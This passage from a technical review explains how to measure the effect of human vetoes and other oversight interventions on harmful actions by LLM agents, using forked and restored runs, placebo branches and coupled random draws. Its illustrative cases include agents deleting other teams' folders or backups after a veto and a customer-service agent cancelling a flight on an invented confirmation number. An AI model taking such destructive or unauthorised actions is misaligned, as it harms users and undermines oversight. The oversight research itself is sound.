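| Dong and colleagues | File copy and re-executed prefix | 0.31 s | 14.2 s |
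| Yu and colleagues | Shepherd | 0.14 s | 0.15 s |
| Yu and colleagues | Docker | 0.73 s | 0.83 s |
| Yu and colleagues | Full copy of the files | 53.5 s | 25.9 s |

The two groups used different machines and workloads, so the times are comparable only within each group. Yu and colleagues report that a fork took 10 kilobytes of storage in Shepherd, 30 kilobytes in Docker and 8.3 gigabytes as a full copy. DeltaBox is fast partly because it keeps frozen processes in memory. Without limits on these processes, memory use grew 4.7-fold within 28 checkpoints. Akewar and Ranjan used simpler checkpoints, which archived the working files and the agent's saved state and took 4.41 seconds each to create.

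For an experiment on harm, the choice between the faster tools should depend on what each one restores, because the difference in speed matters little. A thousand restorations would take about seven minutes with E2B and two seconds with DeltaBox, and both are short compared with the time the model needs to run a thousand continuations. Re-executing the prefix each time instead would add almost four hours.

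DeltaBox does not save files outside the task's own area, a limitation that matters more for this purpose. It runs many branches inside one virtual machine and gives each its own copy of the task's files, but the branches share the files outside that area. This is reasonable for fixing bugs in a code repository, but an agent's side effects often fall outside the saved area. If an agent deleted another team's folder in the allow branch, the folder could be gone from the veto branch too. An experimenter would have to extend the saved area to everything the agent can reach, or give each branch its own virtual machine.

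### Identical snapshots that continue differently

Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested whether snapshots with identical contents lead to identical runs. They used AgentCE-Bench, an environment in which agents fill in hidden parts of a grid by calling tools, and wrote their own code to save and restore it. A fixed script with the correct answers replaced the language model, making the calls and retrying any that failed, so any difference between runs had to come from the environment.

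To compare snapshots, the researchers computed a hash of each one, a short fingerprint that changes if any saved value changes. The snapshots were perfect by the usual standard. When all tools worked reliably, five restored copies of a state had the same hash in all 144 checks. The hashes also changed after each of 45 deliberate edits to single values.

They then made tool calls fail at random, with a probability of 5% or 20%, and continued from 24 saved states. Although the five copies of each state had identical hashes, their continuations differed for 17 of the 24 states at the 5% failure rate and for 22 at the 20% rate. The environment used a random sequence to decide which calls failed, and the snapshots did not record the position in that sequence.

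Fixing the seed might seem to solve this. Pakhomov and Nijkamp repeated the experiment with one seed for each state and counted the states in which runs diverged:

| Comparison | Diverged at 5% failures | Diverged at 20% failures |
|---|---|---|
| Two fresh runs with the same seed | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Live run and re-executed prefix | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Live run and restored snapshot | 9 of 24 | 20 of 24 |
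| Five restored copies with one another | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Live run and snapshot with random position restored | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

The live run had already used part of its random sequence when it reached the fork, but each restored process restarted the sequence from the beginning. The five copies therefore had the same tool failures as one another, but not as the live run. They matched the live run about as often as they would have with unrelated random numbers. An experimenter who compared only the copies would have found perfect agreement and wrongly concluded that the restoration worked.

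The divergence disappeared once the researchers saved and restored the position in the random number sequence. Re-executing the prefix also worked, because it drew the same random numbers as the original run. A tool that saves a program's entire memory would normally save this position too, if that program is the one that draws the numbers.

The final grade was the same in every comparison, even when the sequence of successful and failed calls differed, because the script kept retrying until it succeeded. A researcher who compared only the final grades would have missed the fault and reported perfect fidelity.

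A failed call might affect a language model more, because it enters the model's history and may lead it to try something else, as the failed upload did with Anthropic's agent. If a restored run contains different tool failures, it may also contain different opportunities for harm. But Pakhomov and Nijkamp did not test this. The measurement in their workshop position paper shows that a standard check can miss a fault in one environment, but not how often the fault occurs elsewhere or how much it changes the behaviour of real agents.

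### Which claims need an exact replay

Pakhomov and Nijkamp distinguish two standards for a restored state. Exact replay requires a restored run given the same actions and random numbers to repeat the reference run bit for bit. Equality in distribution is weaker and lets individual runs differ, as long as each outcome is as likely in restored runs as in live ones.

Exact replay is necessary for claims about what would have happened in one particular run. Suppose an agent destroyed a backup after a veto blocked its first deletion, and an investigator wants to know whether the agent would have left the backup intact in that same run without the veto. If the restored run encounters different tool failures, its outcome doesn't answer the question. Experiments that use common random numbers to pair individual continuations also need to control the random sequence. Exact replay may be impossible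 with models that run on a provider's servers, because the same request can produce different text.

The total effect from the fork, τ(h), is an average, so the restored runs only need to match the live run in distribution. Their tool failures can differ from the live run's, provided that failures are equally common and are sampled independently for each continuation. But if every restored process starts from the same seed, all the continuations may encounter the same pattern of failures. An average over thirty continuations would then include thirty samples of the model's behaviour but only one of the environment's.

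If both branches start from a single restored state, the difference between them is still an effect of the intervention in that state, even if the restoration was flawed. However, the result may not apply to the original run, because the live agent may never have been in that state. If the experimenter restores the state separately for each branch, the two restorations could also differ from each other, which would bias the comparison.

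For either standard, Pakhomov and Nijkamp want researchers to publish a replay certificate before interpreting their results. The certificate is a measurement of how often restored runs agree with a reference run when nobody has changed anything. The reference must be either the live run or a run rebuilt by re-executing the prefix, since restored copies can all share the same fault. Researchers should choose the required level of agreement in advance, count failed restorations, and show that their check can detect a fault.

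To verify exact replay, researchers compare the runs step by step. To verify equality in distribution, they run many continuations from both the original and the restored state and test whether a chosen measure, such as the rate of harm, differs by less than a preset margin. Finding no statistically significant difference is not enough, because a small experiment can miss a large difference.

Certificates from small samples leave considerable uncertainty. If all 24 states in a random sample agreed, the true rate of disagreement could still be as high as 14%. The 24 states in the AgentCE-Bench experiment were not a random sample, so even this limit does not strictly apply to them. Distributional checks can require much more data. Pakhomov and Nijkamp calculate that a planned experiment on agents' success rates would need about 1,500 independent pairs of runs to show that two rates are within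 five percentage points of each other.

None of the earlier methods they reviewed, including *Causal Agent Replay*, came with a measured certificate. Some designers rely on their system's design instead of measurement. *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026) describes a system for testing conversational agents that saves the full state just before a simulated user replies, so experimenters can try different replies. According to the paper, this design ensures that all earlier turns are replayed exactly, including changes the agent made through its tools. That may be true, but the AgentCE-Bench snapshots also looked complete until somebody compared them with a live run.

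### Effects outside the sandbox

Restoring a snapshot can't undo every action an agent has taken. Yu and colleagues sort actions by how far Shepherd can undo them. It can directly reverse changes to files in the sandbox. For actions such as database writes, it relies on a compensating action that the user has defined. It can't reverse e-mails or calls to a model, so it only records them. Dong and colleagues describe a similar limit for DeltaBox. After a restoration, the agent can repeat a package download, but undoing a write to a remote database requires the remote service to cooperate.

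Compensation doesn't always restore the original state. If an agent cancels an order it placed, the shop may still have a record of the order, and a fraud check may have flagged the account. The second branch then starts from a slightly different state than the first.

Outside services can also let one branch affect the other. If the allow branch deletes a folder in shared cloud storage, the folder will be missing from the veto branch too. Akewar and Ranjan gave each branch an isolated workspace and randomised which branch ran first. Randomising the order keeps interference from always affecting the same branch, but doesn't remove it. The live internet changes even if neither branch touches it, so experimenters should at least run the two branches close together in time.

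People are the hardest part of the state to restore. A colleague can't unread the agent's message, and a person who vetoed an action remembers doing so. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026), a methodology for field studies, says that an experimenter working in a physical setting can usually fork only a digital representation of what was observed there. It requires the study to label the result as applying to the representation, not the setting.

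### What stand-ins do to the results

The usual solution is to replace outside services with mocks, programs inside the sandbox that imitate them. A mock mail server accepts messages without delivering them, and a simulated user answers the agent's questions. The experimenter can save and restore these like any other program. An alternative is to hold real messages until the run ends, but then nobody replies to them while the agent is working.

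Mocks let both branches start from the same state, so the comparison is fair within the simulated world. Whether the effect would be the same in the real world depends on how well the mocks respond to whatever the agent does. This is a particular problem for vetoes. Suppose an experimenter builds a mock storage service from recordings of unguided runs. The recordings cover only what those runs requested, so when a vetoed agent tries something else, the mock may return an error or an empty folder. The agent might then give up, making the veto look safer than it is, or try a more drastic approach, making it look more dangerous. Discarding the runs with unexpected requests would not help, because the veto probably caused many of those requests.

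Mocks also limit which harms an experimenter can count. A mock mail server can record that the agent sent a confidential file to the wrong address, but not whether the recipient would have opened it or passed it on. The experimenter can count each such message as a harm, as long as the same rule applies in both branches. But if the agent sends a few seriously harmful messages in one branch and many trivial ones in the other, the count could make the less harmful branch look worse.

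Experimenters can test a mock much as they test a restored state. They can run agents without any intervention, some with the real service and some with the mock, and compare what the agents do. This is safe only if agents can't cause harm by using the real service, as with a read-only search tool. The test should also include the unusual requests that agents make after a veto, because a mock that works for unguided agents may fail for guided ones.

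## Chance after the fork, and the choice of fork points

Even when a run is restored perfectly, continuations of the same branch can end differently because the model's output is partly random. To estimate τ(h), experimenters therefore have to decide how many continuations to run and which steps to fork.

### One continuation is one draw

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it assigns a probability to every possible token, and a sampler picks one at random according to those probabilities. The model then uses the text so far, including the chosen token, to compute the next probabilities, so one different token can change everything that follows.

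Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran three coding models in two harnesses and at two sampling settings, ten times each on 500 programming tasks. The share of tasks solved differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between the best and worst of ten runs of the same setup. Results on single tasks varied far more. One agent solved 34.4% of the tasks on an average attempt. Given five attempts, it solved 52.9% of them at least once but only 15.5% every time. It therefore had mixed results on 37.4% of the tasks, and a single attempt at one of these would have been a poor guide to the agent's success rate.

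Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how strongly the sampler favours likely tokens, may not remove all the chance from an agent's runs. At temperature 0 the sampler always takes the most likely token, yet Bjarnason and colleagues found that one agent still solved anywhere from 19.8% to 25.2% of the tasks. Another agent's success rate fell from 31.4% at its usual temperature to 20.4% at temperature 0. A forked experiment at temperature 0 may therefore still need many continuations, and it may estimate the effect of a veto on an agent noticeably different from the one in use.

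Single replies vary too. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), exact repeats of a prompt at temperature 0 gave distinct outputs in about 24% of runs with gpt-4o-mini and 9% with a small Llama model. The company Thinking Machines Lab, quoted by Willison (2025), attributes such variation to changes in batch size. A provider's servers process requests in batches whose size changes with the load, and this slightly affects the arithmetic, so other people's requests can change the reply to an identical prompt.

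*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that these disturbances have a negligible effect on token probabilities close to 0 or 1 but a significant one on probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8. A fork where the agent could easily go either way is therefore especially hard to repeat. According to *Causal Agent Replay*, a local model avoids this problem and replays exactly if it handles one request at a time with a fixed seed. Exact replay helps with debugging, but not with estimating an average.

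### The placebo branch

A placebo branch goes through the same restoration as the intervention branch and then repeats the agent's original action, so comparing the two removes the effect of restarting. The original run is already available as a baseline, but comparing the intervention branch with it would mix the effect of the intervention with any effect of stopping and restoring the run.

Suppose that 100 original runs of the server task caused 44 harms, the placebo continuations caused 50, and the veto continuations caused 30. If we ignore chance, restarting added 6 harms and the veto prevented 20. If we had compared the veto continuations with the original runs instead, we would have concluded that the veto prevented only 14.

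When the intervention is a veto, the allow branch serves as the placebo, provided that it also starts from a restored state. If a reviewer takes two minutes to refuse an action, the allow branch should also wait two minutes. When the intervention is advice, the placebo branch repeats the agent's next action without the advice. In both cases, the agent samples the later steps anew, so some placebo runs will avoid a harm that occurred in the original run. Without the placebo branch, the experimenter would credit the intervention with these recoveries.

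Comparing the two branches removes only the restart effects they share. For example, if the restoration stops a nightly backup job without any warning, the loss may matter only to agents that delete something else after a veto. The veto would then look more harmful than it is in live runs, and the placebo branch wouldn't correct this.

### Redrawing one step of a run

*Causal Agent Replay* presents a tool for finding the step that caused an agent's failure. The tool can do five things to a step of a recorded run:

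- draw the agent's action again from the same model
- force a particular action
- replace the result that a tool returned
- edit the history that the agent receives
- switch to a different model from that step on

After any of these, the agent continues to the end several times, and the tool compares the distribution of outcomes with the outcome of the recorded run.

The paper calls the first operation, redrawing the step, the null intervention, but it isn't a placebo, because the new action may differ from the original one. In the constructed server example, permission led to 0.5 harms per prefix and a veto to 0.3. Suppose an agent asked to choose again at the fork would propose the deletion 30% of the time and otherwise consult the user, which leads to 0.05 harms on average. Redrawing the step then gives 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.185 harms. The veto prevents 0.2 harms compared with the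 placebo branch but adds 0.115 compared with redrawing. Once the agent has proposed the deletion, a veto therefore leads to less harm than permission, but making the agent choose again would lead to even less.

Redrawing a step is also a confusing way to locate a cause, because the agent then retakes every later step too. Suppose a customer-service agent looks up an order, decides to grant an improper refund, and issues it. Assume that the lookup doesn't affect the decision, that the agent decides to grant the refund 40% of the time, and that it always issues a refund it has decided to grant. Redrawing the decision lowers the probability of an improper refund from 100% to 40%. Redrawing the lookup lowers it by the same amount, because the agent then makes the decision again. Redrawing the final step leaves the probability at 100%.

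The tool therefore attributes the failure to the latest step at which redrawing still has an effect whose confidence interval excludes zero. The paper calls this step the point of commitment. In the refund example, it's the decision. With few continuations, however, the interval for a step that matters may include zero, and the rule then selects an earlier step. In a run with many steps, a late step may also appear to have an effect by chance.

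Some failures require two mistakes. The paper handles these with Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages a step's contribution over the possible combinations of other steps held fixed or redrawn. In its test case, the outcome is bad only if two steps both go wrong, and each goes wrong in 30% of redraws. Redrawing one step while holding the other fixed lowers the probability of a bad outcome by 0.7. The two effects add up to 1.4, but redrawing both steps lowers the probability by only 0.91. Shapley values split the 0.91 equally, giving each step 0.455, and the tool's estimates were 0.44 and 0.45.

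The paper validates the tool only on small artificial models with a cause planted in advance. The tests show that the calculations work when the causal structure is known and simple, but they don't show that the tool finds the step that caused a real agent's failure.

### Using the same random draws in both branches

Experimenters can reduce the noise in a comparison by using the same random numbers in both branches (called common random numbers), so that neither branch is luckier. For example, they can make a mock tool that fails at random fail on the same calls in both branches, and give the language model's sampler the same random input in each.

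Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, proposed a way of sharing random inputs between choices among several options. They wanted to identify individual patients who would have fared differently under another treatment policy. Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone (2026), in *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?*, apply the method to an agent's tokens. The sampler draws a random number U for each token v from the Gumbel distribution, adds it to the logarithm of the token's probability P, and picks the token with the highest score:

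chosen token = argmax over v of (log P(v) + U(v))

The Gumbel distribution ensures that this procedure picks each token with exactly its probability P. To couple two branches, the experimenter uses the same values of U in both.

Suppose the next token can only be *delete*, *ask* or *list*. The probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 after permission, and 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 after a veto. The table gives the scores for two random draws:

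| Random draw (delete, ask, list) | Branch | Delete | Ask | List | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 1.1, −0.3 | Allow | −0.49 | −0.10 | −1.91 | ask |
| 0.2, 1.1, −0.3 | Veto | −1.00 | 0.41 | −1.91 | ask |
| 0.9, 0.6, −0.3 | Allow | 0.21 | −0.60 | −1.91 | delete |
| 0.9, 0.6, −0.3 | Veto | −0.30 | −0.09 | −1.91 | ask |

With the first draw, both branches choose the same token. With the second, the veto changes the choice from *delete* to *ask*. Over many draws, the coupled branches would agree 77% of the time, compared with 34% if each branch drew its own numbers. When the choices differ, the veto has always made the veto branch's token more likely relative to the allow branch's token, so in this example a veto can change *delete* to *ask* but never *ask* to *delete*.

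Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, derive how much precision such a coupling gains. For the harm Y in the two branches,

Var(difference, independent draws) = Var(difference, shared draws) + 2 Cov(Y_veto, Y_allow)

The covariance term accounts for random draws shared between the two branches. If the same draws tend to produce harm in both, the covariance is positive and the experimenter needs fewer continuations. The average difference stays the same, because sharing draws changes only how the outcomes pair up. Corvelo Benz and colleagues tested this by comparing different models on the same questions. Sharing draws cut the number of samples needed for a given accuracy by 40% for two Llama models of different sizes, and by up to 75% for very similar models. Someone who controls the sampler can do this with almost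 no extra work by running both models with the same random seed, but users of a hosted model usually can't.

### Why the coupling weakens

The benefit of coupling depends on how similar the compared runs are. When Corvelo Benz and colleagues compared very different models, the scores were essentially uncorrelated, and coupling gave no benefit. The branches of a forked run use the same model, but their contexts diverge as they continue. If the agent writes even one extra token in one branch, every later random draw applies to a different place in the text, so a draw that picks a verb in one branch may pick part of a filename in the other. Starting a separate set of draws at each step limits this misalignment, but the same step may still be a search in one branch and a deletion in the other.

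Even matching tokens can have different meanings. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a text adventure in which an agent meets a bear and chooses option 2, which is to hide. In another scene it meets a lion, and option 2 is to face the animal. Someone who reuses the random draws from the bear scene would predict that the agent is more likely to confront the lion, because it chose option 2 before. The same problem would arise if a vetoed agent chose from a renumbered list of folders. The covariance could even become negative, and sharing draws would then make the estimate less precise.

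Pona and colleagues suggest carrying over the meaning of the action, such as caution or courage, instead of the token. The experimenter then has to choose the categories, and the answer depends on that choice.

Environments are also difficult to replay because their randomness may not be recorded. Farzaneh and colleagues asked what an agent configuring a simulated 5G base station would have done if its user had made a different request. They reused the agent's recorded token noise and estimated the network's hidden randomness from the original results. Their average error in predicting throughput was 0.15, compared with 0.28 for running the system again with the new request. However, they defined the correct answer as a rerun with the original random seed, which favours methods that try to recover the original randomness. Each episode also contained only one round of action and feedback,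 so the result doesn't show that the coupling would last through a long run. *Causal Agent Replay* leaves common random numbers for future work because they are difficult to apply when contexts diverge.

### What depends on the coupling

There are many ways to share random draws between runs, and they can give different answers about what would have happened. Oberst and Sontag show this with four possible outcomes, here called A to D. Their probabilities are 0.25, 0.25, 0.30 and 0.20 without the intervention, and 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.50 with it. One way to draw an outcome is to lay the probabilities end to end between 0 and 1 and see where a random number falls. Suppose the run without the intervention ended in B, so the number was between 0.25 and 0.50. The same number gives C after the intervention if the outcomes are in the order A, B, C, D, but it gives D if the order is A, B, D, C.

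Both orders produce the correct probabilities in each branch, so no amount of data could show which one is right. The Gumbel method rules out C here because the intervention made C less likely and left B unchanged. That is an intuitively appealing assumption about how to match the two worlds, but no experiment can confirm it.

The total effect τ(h) avoids this problem because it needs only the average of each branch, but a count of the runs in which a veto prevented or caused harm depends on how the branches' random draws are paired. Suppose harm occurs with probability 0.5 after permission and 0.3 after a veto, and depends on a single choice between two tokens. With independent draws, the veto prevents the harm in 35% of pairs and causes it in 15%. With the Gumbel coupling, it prevents the harm in 20% and never causes it. The difference in harm rates is 20 percentage points in both cases,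 but vetoes appear to cause harm only when the draws are independent.

Sharing random draws can also change rankings. In an invented example from Corvelo Benz and colleagues, the model that wins the fewest pairwise comparisons with independent draws wins the most with shared ones. An experimenter comparing a veto, advice and a handover should therefore rank them by average harm, not by how often each beats the others in matched pairs.

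### How many prefixes and continuations

Suppose an experimenter forks n independent prefixes, runs k continuations of each branch with independent draws, and averages the differences. The variance of that average is

(σ_b² + 2σ_w²/k) / n

Here σ_b² is the variance of the true effect τ(h) across prefixes, and σ_w² is the variance of harm across continuations of one branch from one prefix. Both branches contribute noise, hence the factor of 2. If the branches have different variances, the sum of those variances replaces 2σ_w².

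Suppose σ_b² is 0.04 and σ_w² is 0.2, roughly the variance of a harm that occurs in 28% of continuations. With 100 prefixes and five continuations per branch, the variance of the estimate is (0.04 + 0.08)/100, so the standard error is 0.035. Using 500 prefixes with one continuation per branch also takes 1,000 continuations but lowers the standard error to 0.030. Extra continuations per branch reduce only the noise within prefixes, not the variance between them, so 100 prefixes would leave a standard error of 0.020 even with unlimited continuations. Extra prefixes reduce the contribution of both.

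Common random numbers likewise affect only the noise within prefixes. If they produced a correlation of 0.5 between the branches, the standard error of the first design would fall from 0.035 to 0.028.

New prefixes aren't free, because the agent has to work its way to each fork. Let c0 be the cost of obtaining a prefix and c1 the cost of a pair of continuations, one in each branch. For a fixed budget, the best number of continuations per branch is

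k = √(2σ_w²c0 / (σ_b²c1))

If a prefix costs 2.5 times as much as a pair of continuations, this gives √(10 × 2.5) = 5. The table compares designs that all cost as much as 750 pairs of continuations:

| Continuations per branch (k) | Affordable prefixes | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 214 | 0.045 |
| 2 | 167 | 0.038 |
| 5 | 100 | 0.035 |
| 10 | 60 | 0.037 |
| 20 | 33 | 0.042 |

The standard error changes little for k between 2 and 10, so a rough pilot study is enough to choose k. The experimenter should run at least two continuations per branch from some prefixes, because otherwise the data can't separate variation between prefixes from chance variation within them.

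An investigation of one incident concerns a single prefix, so σ_b² drops out of the calculation and only more continuations can reduce the standard error. With σ_w² at 0.2, five continuations per branch give a standard error of 0.28, which is too large to be useful for most purposes. Reducing it to 0.05 takes 160 continuations per branch.

All these formulas assume independent prefixes. If an experimenter forks one run at five proposed deletions, the five prefixes share a task, a set of files and much of their history, so their effects are likely to be similar. Suppose 100 forks come from 20 runs, five from each, and the measured effects within a run have a correlation of 0.5. The variance is then 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5 = 3 times as large as the formula implies, and the standard error is 0.060 instead of 0.035. The 100 forks give about the same precision as 33 independent ones. The experimenter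 can account for this by averaging the effects within each run and calculating the standard error from the 20 averages. Several runs of the same task can be correlated in the same way, in which case the effects should be averaged within each task instead.

### Which steps to fork

An average of τ(h) depends partly on which prefixes are chosen as fork points. It is safest to choose them by a rule fixed before looking at any outcomes, such as a random step from each run or the first proposed deletion. Random steps give an estimate for ordinary steps, but most of those are harmless reads and searches where a veto prevents nothing. An experimenter can sample risky-looking steps more often, as long as each step has a known chance of selection. Weighting each result by the inverse of that chance recovers the average over all steps.

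Forking at every irreversible action concentrates the effort where a veto is most likely to matter, and it matches the practice of companies that require approval for such actions. The experimenter has to classify each action from what was knowable at the time, because a rule that selects only deletions that turned out to destroy something valuable uses the outcome to choose the fork points. This design never tests a veto at reversible steps, which can also lead to harm, for example when an agent temporarily opens a private folder to everyone and somebody copies the contents.

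Many investigations instead start from a failure and work backward to find a promising place to intervene. This makes them prone to regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme results to be followed by more ordinary ones. Suppose 1,000 runs each have a 10% chance of causing harm from a given step onward, and 100 of them do. An experimenter forks those 100 runs at that step and gives the agent some useless advice. About 10 continuations cause harm, so the advice seems to have prevented harm in 90 runs. A placebo branch would also produce about 10 harms, showing that the advice had no effect.

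Even with a placebo branch, the failed runs aren't representative of all runs. Suppose half of the 1,000 prefixes have a 2% risk of harm and half have 18%. About 100 runs fail, but 90 of them come from the riskier half, so the average risk among the failed runs' prefixes is 16.4%. A veto that halves every risk would prevent 8.2 harms per 100 replays of failed runs, but only 5 per 100 replays of all runs. The larger figure is correct for runs like those that failed, but a company can't use it to predict the veto's effect across all its runs.

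Searching a failed run for the most influential step also introduces bias. If an experimenter tests an intervention at 20 steps where it has no effect, and each estimate has a standard error of 0.1, the largest measured benefit will average about 0.19. The experimenter can avoid this bias by choosing the step with one set of continuations and estimating its effect with a new set.

### Estimating the rate of rare harms

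Serious harms may be so rare that ordinary sampling misses them. If 1,000 independent continuations contain no harm, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%. Multilevel splitting, a technique from physics and reliability engineering, breaks a rare event into a series of less rare ones. If a run has to pass through levels 1 to m to reach the harm, then

P(harm) = P(level 1) × P(level 2 | level 1) × … × P(level m | level m − 1)

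where level m is the harm itself. On the server, the levels might be finding the backup directory, opening another team's folder and deleting it. The experimenter runs 100 continuations from the fork and saves the state of each one that finds the directory. The next 100 continuations start from those saved states, and the experimenter again saves those that open another team's folder. A third round of 100 starts from there. If 10% succeed in each round, the estimated probability of harm is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001. Under ideal conditions, these 300 partial runs are as precise as about 3,700 complete ones. The real gain is smaller, since continuations that start from the same saved state resemble one another.

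Splitting estimates the harm rate itself, so an experimenter can apply it to both branches and subtract one rate from the other. But the levels have to cover every route to the harm. A vetoed agent might delete the backups with a broad command without opening the directory. The experimenter should count such a run as having passed all the levels, or the estimate for the veto branch will be too low.

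### Searching for harmful continuations

Other methods look for harmful cases directly. *Toward a Principled Framework for Agent Safety Measurement* (Lin, Suri and colleagues, 2026) describes BOA, which explores an agent's possible runs as a tree. BOA extends the agent's text four tokens at a time, trying up to ten alternatives, and uses another language model to judge the results. It searches many branches at first, then concentrates on those that look unsafe. It abandons any branch that is much less likely than typical text of the same length.

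Lin and colleagues define an agent's safety score as the probability of the safe runs divided by the probability of all the runs above the likelihood cutoff. If the search were complete, the score would be a rate, but only for those runs. Any single long run is improbable, so the runs below the cutoff could together account for much of the agent's behaviour.

In their experiments, however, Lin and colleagues report the fraction of explored runs that the judge considered safe, which can be very different from the probability that the agent acts safely. If an agent has one safe run with a probability of 95% and five unsafe ones with a probability of 1% each, a search that finds all six would give a safety score of only one in six. The score of 0.88 for Llama-3.1 70B therefore doesn't imply a 12% chance of harm. But because all four tested models had handled these prompts safely when they always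 chose the most likely token, the score does suggest that a single run of each prompt had missed unsafe behaviour. If the environment is deterministic and the judge is correct, BOA can also provide a lower bound on the harm rate, which is the sum of the probabilities of the distinct harmful runs it finds.

*Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* describes DIVERT, a system that searches for unusual conversations instead of unlikely tokens. After a simulated customer and an agent finish a conversation, a language model picks the customer turn where a different reply would change the conversation most. The model writes three alternative replies, and DIVERT continues from a snapshot with the one least similar to the original. In one test, a customer falsely claimed to have travel insurance, and the agent correctly declined to cancel the flight. In the new branch, the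 customer supplied an invented confirmation number, and the agent cancelled the flight.

Twelve complete runs per task revealed 13.6 failures per 100,000 tokens, while eight complete runs and four branches revealed 16.2. The number of tasks with at least one failure rose from 78 to 81. When the researchers chose the fork but let the simulated customer reply normally instead of unusually, they found 15.1 failures per 100,000 tokens, but in only 75 tasks. Most of the gain in efficiency therefore came from choosing where to branch and not repeating the beginning, while the unusual replies helped find failures in more tasks.

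These figures aren't harm rates, because the failures are failed customer-service tasks and DIVERT deliberately selects replies without regard to how often real customers would send them. An experimenter can still use the cases it finds to plan a measurement. For example, after discovering that an agent accepts invented confirmation numbers, one could estimate from real conversations how often customers offer a number that the agent can't verify, then fork a random sample of those conversations to measure how often the agent accepts the number.

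## Forked experiments with language-model agents

Several research groups have restored a language-model agent partway through a task and run more than one branch from that point. Most tested whether an intervention helps the agent finish the task, and few measured harm. Their results are still relevant to harm because they show how much of an intervention's effect depends on what the agent does afterwards.

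### When high risk is not a reason to intervene

Many oversight systems estimate the probability that an agent will fail and step in when the estimate crosses a threshold. *Calibration Is Not Control* tests this rule in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. Two small language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, attempted the chores. The researchers then re-executed the runs up to chosen steps and kept a re-executed prefix only if it matched the original run at every step.

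From each prefix, the agent continued, handed the task to ALFWorld's built-in planner, or quit. Quitting scored 0. In the other two branches, success scored 1 point and failure scored -1, with 0.01 deducted for each further step and another 0.05 for a handover.

The researchers used the results to train controllers, simple statistical models that use features of the prefix, such as the type of chore and the number of steps so far, to choose a branch. They tested the controllers on 568 prefixes from tasks not used in training.

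Among prefixes with a predicted failure risk above 0.7, handing over to the planner was the best choice for 46% and quitting was best for 48%, so a high risk score didn't show whether the planner could still make the run succeed.

Estimating the risk more accurately doesn't solve this. The agents' own confidence scores were badly calibrated, so their stated probabilities didn't match how often they succeeded. A standard correction cut the average error from 0.463 to 0.006, but the controllers' decisions didn't improve. The correction changes the scores but keeps the prefixes in the same order, so a threshold can only divide them in ways that were already possible with the uncorrected scores.

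What did help was training on the results of the handover branch. The study measures the cost of bad decisions as regret, the value of the best branch minus the value of the branch that the controller chose. The table gives the average regret for controllers that used the same features but learned to predict different things:

| What the controller learned to predict | Regret |
|---|---|
| Whether the agent fails if it continues | 0.513 |
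| The value of continuing | 0.451 |
| The value of handing over minus the value of continuing | 0.152 |
| Whether the handover succeeds | 0.124 |
| The value of handing over | 0.094 |
| The values of handing over and continuing, separately | 0.069 |

The third row is the study's version of τ(h), and it did worse than the value of handing over alone. When quitting is an option, the difference between two branches isn't enough to decide, because both may be worse than stopping. A supervisor who can veto an action or end the run would likewise need to know the expected harm in each branch as well as the difference between them.

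### Lucky branches and inflated regret

The regrets in the table are somewhat too high because the researchers ran each branch once and treated whichever did best as the right choice. A branch that won by luck therefore counts as one the controller should have picked. Suppose continuing and handing over each succeed half the time, independently, and success scores 1 and failure 0. Either choice averages 0.5, but at least one branch succeeds in 75% of cases, so the better result averages 0.75. Every controller then appears to have an average regret of 0.25, although none could do better.

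This inflation is the same for all controllers tested on the same branches, so subtracting one regret from another removes it. The drop from 0.51 to 0.09 is therefore more reliable than either number alone.

The researchers also checked how much chance affected the results by testing both options, continuing and handing over, five times each from 72 ALFWorld prefixes. The best choice changed for only 3 of them. The advantage of a trained controller over a failure threshold was 0.396 with single continuations and 0.395 with averages of five. One continuation per branch was enough here, perhaps partly because a planner that carries out its own plan varies less between runs than an agent that chooses every step. It would not be enough for a harm that occurs in one continuation out of fifty.

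The study repeated the comparison in ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments, where training on the branches lowered regret from 0.245 to 0.169. The ScienceWorld prefixes came from the known correct solution to each task, so they contain none of the agent's own mistakes, and the agent might rarely reach such states by itself. An experimenter who chose prefixes this way to study harm would miss the situations that careless agents create.

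A good rule for when to intervene helps little if the intervention seldom changes the result. On two sets of reasoning questions, where the intervention only asked the same model to check its answer, the gains were 0.029 and 0.019, and the smaller one could be due to chance.

### The controllers in complete runs

The researchers trained the controllers on data from forks and also tested them on complete runs of 300 new ALFWorld tasks. In these runs, they replaced the planner with GPT-5.4, a much stronger model, and the controllers chose again after every step.

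| Policy | Success | Failure | Quit | Handovers | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always continue | 24% | 76% | 0% | 0% | −0.719 |
| Always hand over | 40% | 60% | 0% | 100% | −0.391 |
| Hand over when failure looks likely | 37% | 36% | 27% | 48% | −0.146 |
| Controller trained on branches | 45% | 27% | 28% | 35% | 0.020 |
| Quit at the first decision | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | −0.010 |

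The controller trained on branches succeeded more often than the failure threshold and needed fewer handovers. It also did better than always handing over, so the choice of when to intervene mattered.

In the last row, giving up at once scores only 0.030 less than the best controller, and the paper reports no confidence interval for that difference. The gap is small partly because the scoring subtracts as much for a failure as it adds for a success. The test also doesn't show how much of the controller's advantage came from better handovers and how much from quitting at the right times.

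Treating quitting as worth zero is a simplification that matters more when measuring harm, because an agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave the database in a worse state than if it had finished or never started.

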